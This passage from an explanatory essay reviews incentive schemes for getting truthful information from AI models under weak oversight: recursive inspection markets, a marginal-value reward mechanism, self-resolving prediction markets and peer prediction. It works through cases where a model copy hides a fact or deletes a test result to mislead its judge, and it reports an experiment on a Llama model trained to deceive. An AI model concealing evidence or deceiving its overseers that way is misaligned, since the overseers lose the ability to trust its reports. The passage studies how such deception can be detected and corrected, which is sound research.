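### Asking the market about its own offers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose *recursive inspection* as a remedy. Before buying fact 1, the buyer's model queries the market for information to help it decide whether the purchase is worthwhile. Another seller can then offer fact 2. The model can query the market about that offer too, and so on, down to a fixed depth.

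The model has to remember the information it buys while evaluating other offers. In the paper's example, a buyer must choose between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best, rice is less healthy and raw legumes are toxic. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, another that rice is unhealthy. When the model asks about these offers, a third seller explains that boiling removes the toxins. If the model uses this explanation only to decide what else to buy and then forgets it, the buyer ends up eating rice. A model that remembers the explanation can recommend the boiled legumes.

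Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, a buyer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which each decision uses only information bought to support it. They built a working server for such a market but report no experiments. The proof does not guarantee that anyone will offer the missing fact. If only the first seller knows fact 2, asking the rest of the market about fact 1 will not reveal fact 2.

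### Paying for better decisions

Recursive inspection suits sellers who already have the information. For training AI models, where producing each new argument takes work, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *marginal-value mechanism*. Copies of a model contribute information one after another, and the overseer records what the judge would decide after each contribution. The process stops when the next copy has no expected gain from adding more. The judge then uses all the information to assess how much each contribution improved the decision, and rewards each copy for that improvement minus the effort of producing it.

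In Hubinger's scheme, the arguer earns a reward for moving the prediction in any direction. Here, a copy that moves the judge in the wrong direction can end up worse off if the judge later finds out. The table shows how this rule applies to the two facts, ignoring the resources needed to produce them.

| What the copies reveal | Final forecast | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
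| First reveals both facts | 20% | 0.04 | 0 |
| First reveals fact 1, second reveals fact 2 | 20% | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| First reveals fact 1, second doesn't know fact 2 | 40% | 0.31 | 0 |

If the second copy knows fact 2, the first copy loses money by hiding it, so the first copy reveals both facts and the second has nothing to add. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that equilibrium generally has this form. The first copy chooses the most valuable-looking statement that nobody can profitably challenge, and the others stay silent.

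They assume that all copies have identical information. If only the first copy knows fact 2, the last row applies, and it earns the full 0.31 for misleading the judge. Now suppose that some later copy knows fact 2 and will reveal it with probability q. Hiding the fact then earns an average of 0.31 − 0.36q, compared with 0.04 for revealing it, so hiding earns more unless q is above about 74%. If each later copy independently had a 10% chance of knowing the fact, it would take 13 of them to reach that level. But copies that have read the same files know the same things, and adding more of them won't help if the fact is a test result that the first copy saw and deleted.

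The overseer sees the first copy get the same reward whether fact 2 doesn't exist or only the first copy knows it. The mechanism can therefore train a model to mislead the judge about facts that only the model knows. As in debate, the remedy is to give later participants the first copy's records.

### When the truth is too expensive to defend

Even with identical information, the marginal-value mechanism can fail if some arguments cost much more than others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a judge must choose between options A and B. B is better by 1 unit of value, but the judge initially believes A is better by 1 unit. One argument shows that B is better, a second seems to refute the first, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. The first two arguments are cheap, but the third costs 100 to produce.

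In the best outcome, the first copy would present the argument for B and everyone else would stay silent. But the second copy can earn 1 by presenting the refutation, because nobody will spend 100 to gain 1 by answering it. The first copy would then lose 1, so it says nothing and the judge chooses A.

The result changes if B is better by 150. A third copy would now earn 50 by answering the refutation, so the second copy stays silent because making it would lose 150. The first copy can present the argument for B safely, and nobody has to pay the 100 for a defence. The threat of a defence is enough to protect a true argument as long as the decision is worth more than the defence costs.

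Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a general limit of this kind, in which the judge's loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not yet done so. Such a limit would be reassuring for claims that a short calculation can settle, but much less so for claims that only a huge argument could establish, such as those in the physics debates.

### Markets that never learn the answer

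The marginal-value mechanism bases its payments on the judge's final opinion, which may be wrong. An ordinary prediction market could similarly close on a fixed date and pay traders according to the last price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises doubts about this idea, because such a market is a bubble in which contracts have no value apart from what traders expect others to pay.

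The review also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, whose forecasts were right 75% of the time. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well a market would forecast if everyone knew that the results would not affect payments.

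Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that gives people a reason to be honest even when they know this. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The organiser then pays most participants using the formula above, where p is the previous forecast, p′ is their own and r is the last participant's forecast. The last forecast stands in for the truth because the last participant has seen the most information.

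Paying participants to match the next forecast would not work, because they could influence it. Two confident forecasts that agree also score better than two hesitant ones, so participants would exaggerate to make the next person more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore require at least k further participants between a forecast and the one used to score it, and pay the last k a flat fee. If k is large enough, later evidence outweighs any exaggeration. An organiser who wants to score about 50 participants and needs k = 20 would end the market with probability 1/70 after each forecast.

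They prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same forecast regardless of what they know, nobody improves on the previous forecast and nobody earns a score-based reward. The proof assumes that every participant has some evidence of their own, that these pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and that there is a limit to how informative any one piece can be.

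These assumptions hold less well when one participant has far more information than the others. Suppose ordinary participants have evidence that points to the truth 60% of the time, while an insider's evidence does so 99% of the time. If the insider lies and the others believe it, it takes about 57 further participants on average to bring the forecast back to 50%. By the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues, it would take about 380 to guarantee that the insider can shift the expected final forecast by no more than one percentage point. If the others have no evidence at all, as when a test result has been deleted, the final forecast matches the lie and the insider earns a reward for it.

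### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related idea, *peer prediction*, to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model gets a larger reward the more its answer helps the expert predict the first model's answer, so the expert doesn't need the correct answer. If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 50%, for example, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92.

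In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then tried to reverse the effect. The rewards came from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model about one-sixtieth the size of each copy. Training on these rewards restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the judge was about 50 times the size of the expert.

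They also compared the two methods as tests of honesty. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge identified them less accurately than random guessing would. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. This is evidence that weak supervisors can sometimes cope with a large capability gap.

It is not evidence about private information, because all the models saw the same questions and most of them were trying to answer honestly. An honest answer helps the expert predict the other models' answers because other honest models have reached similar conclusions. If one agent knows that a test failed while the others have read only a report that says it passed, the answer "failed" doesn't help the expert predict what the others will say. It could even lower the agent's score, while repeating the false report could raise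 it. Qiu and colleagues' theory also covers only models that deceive on their own, and they leave collusion as an open problem.
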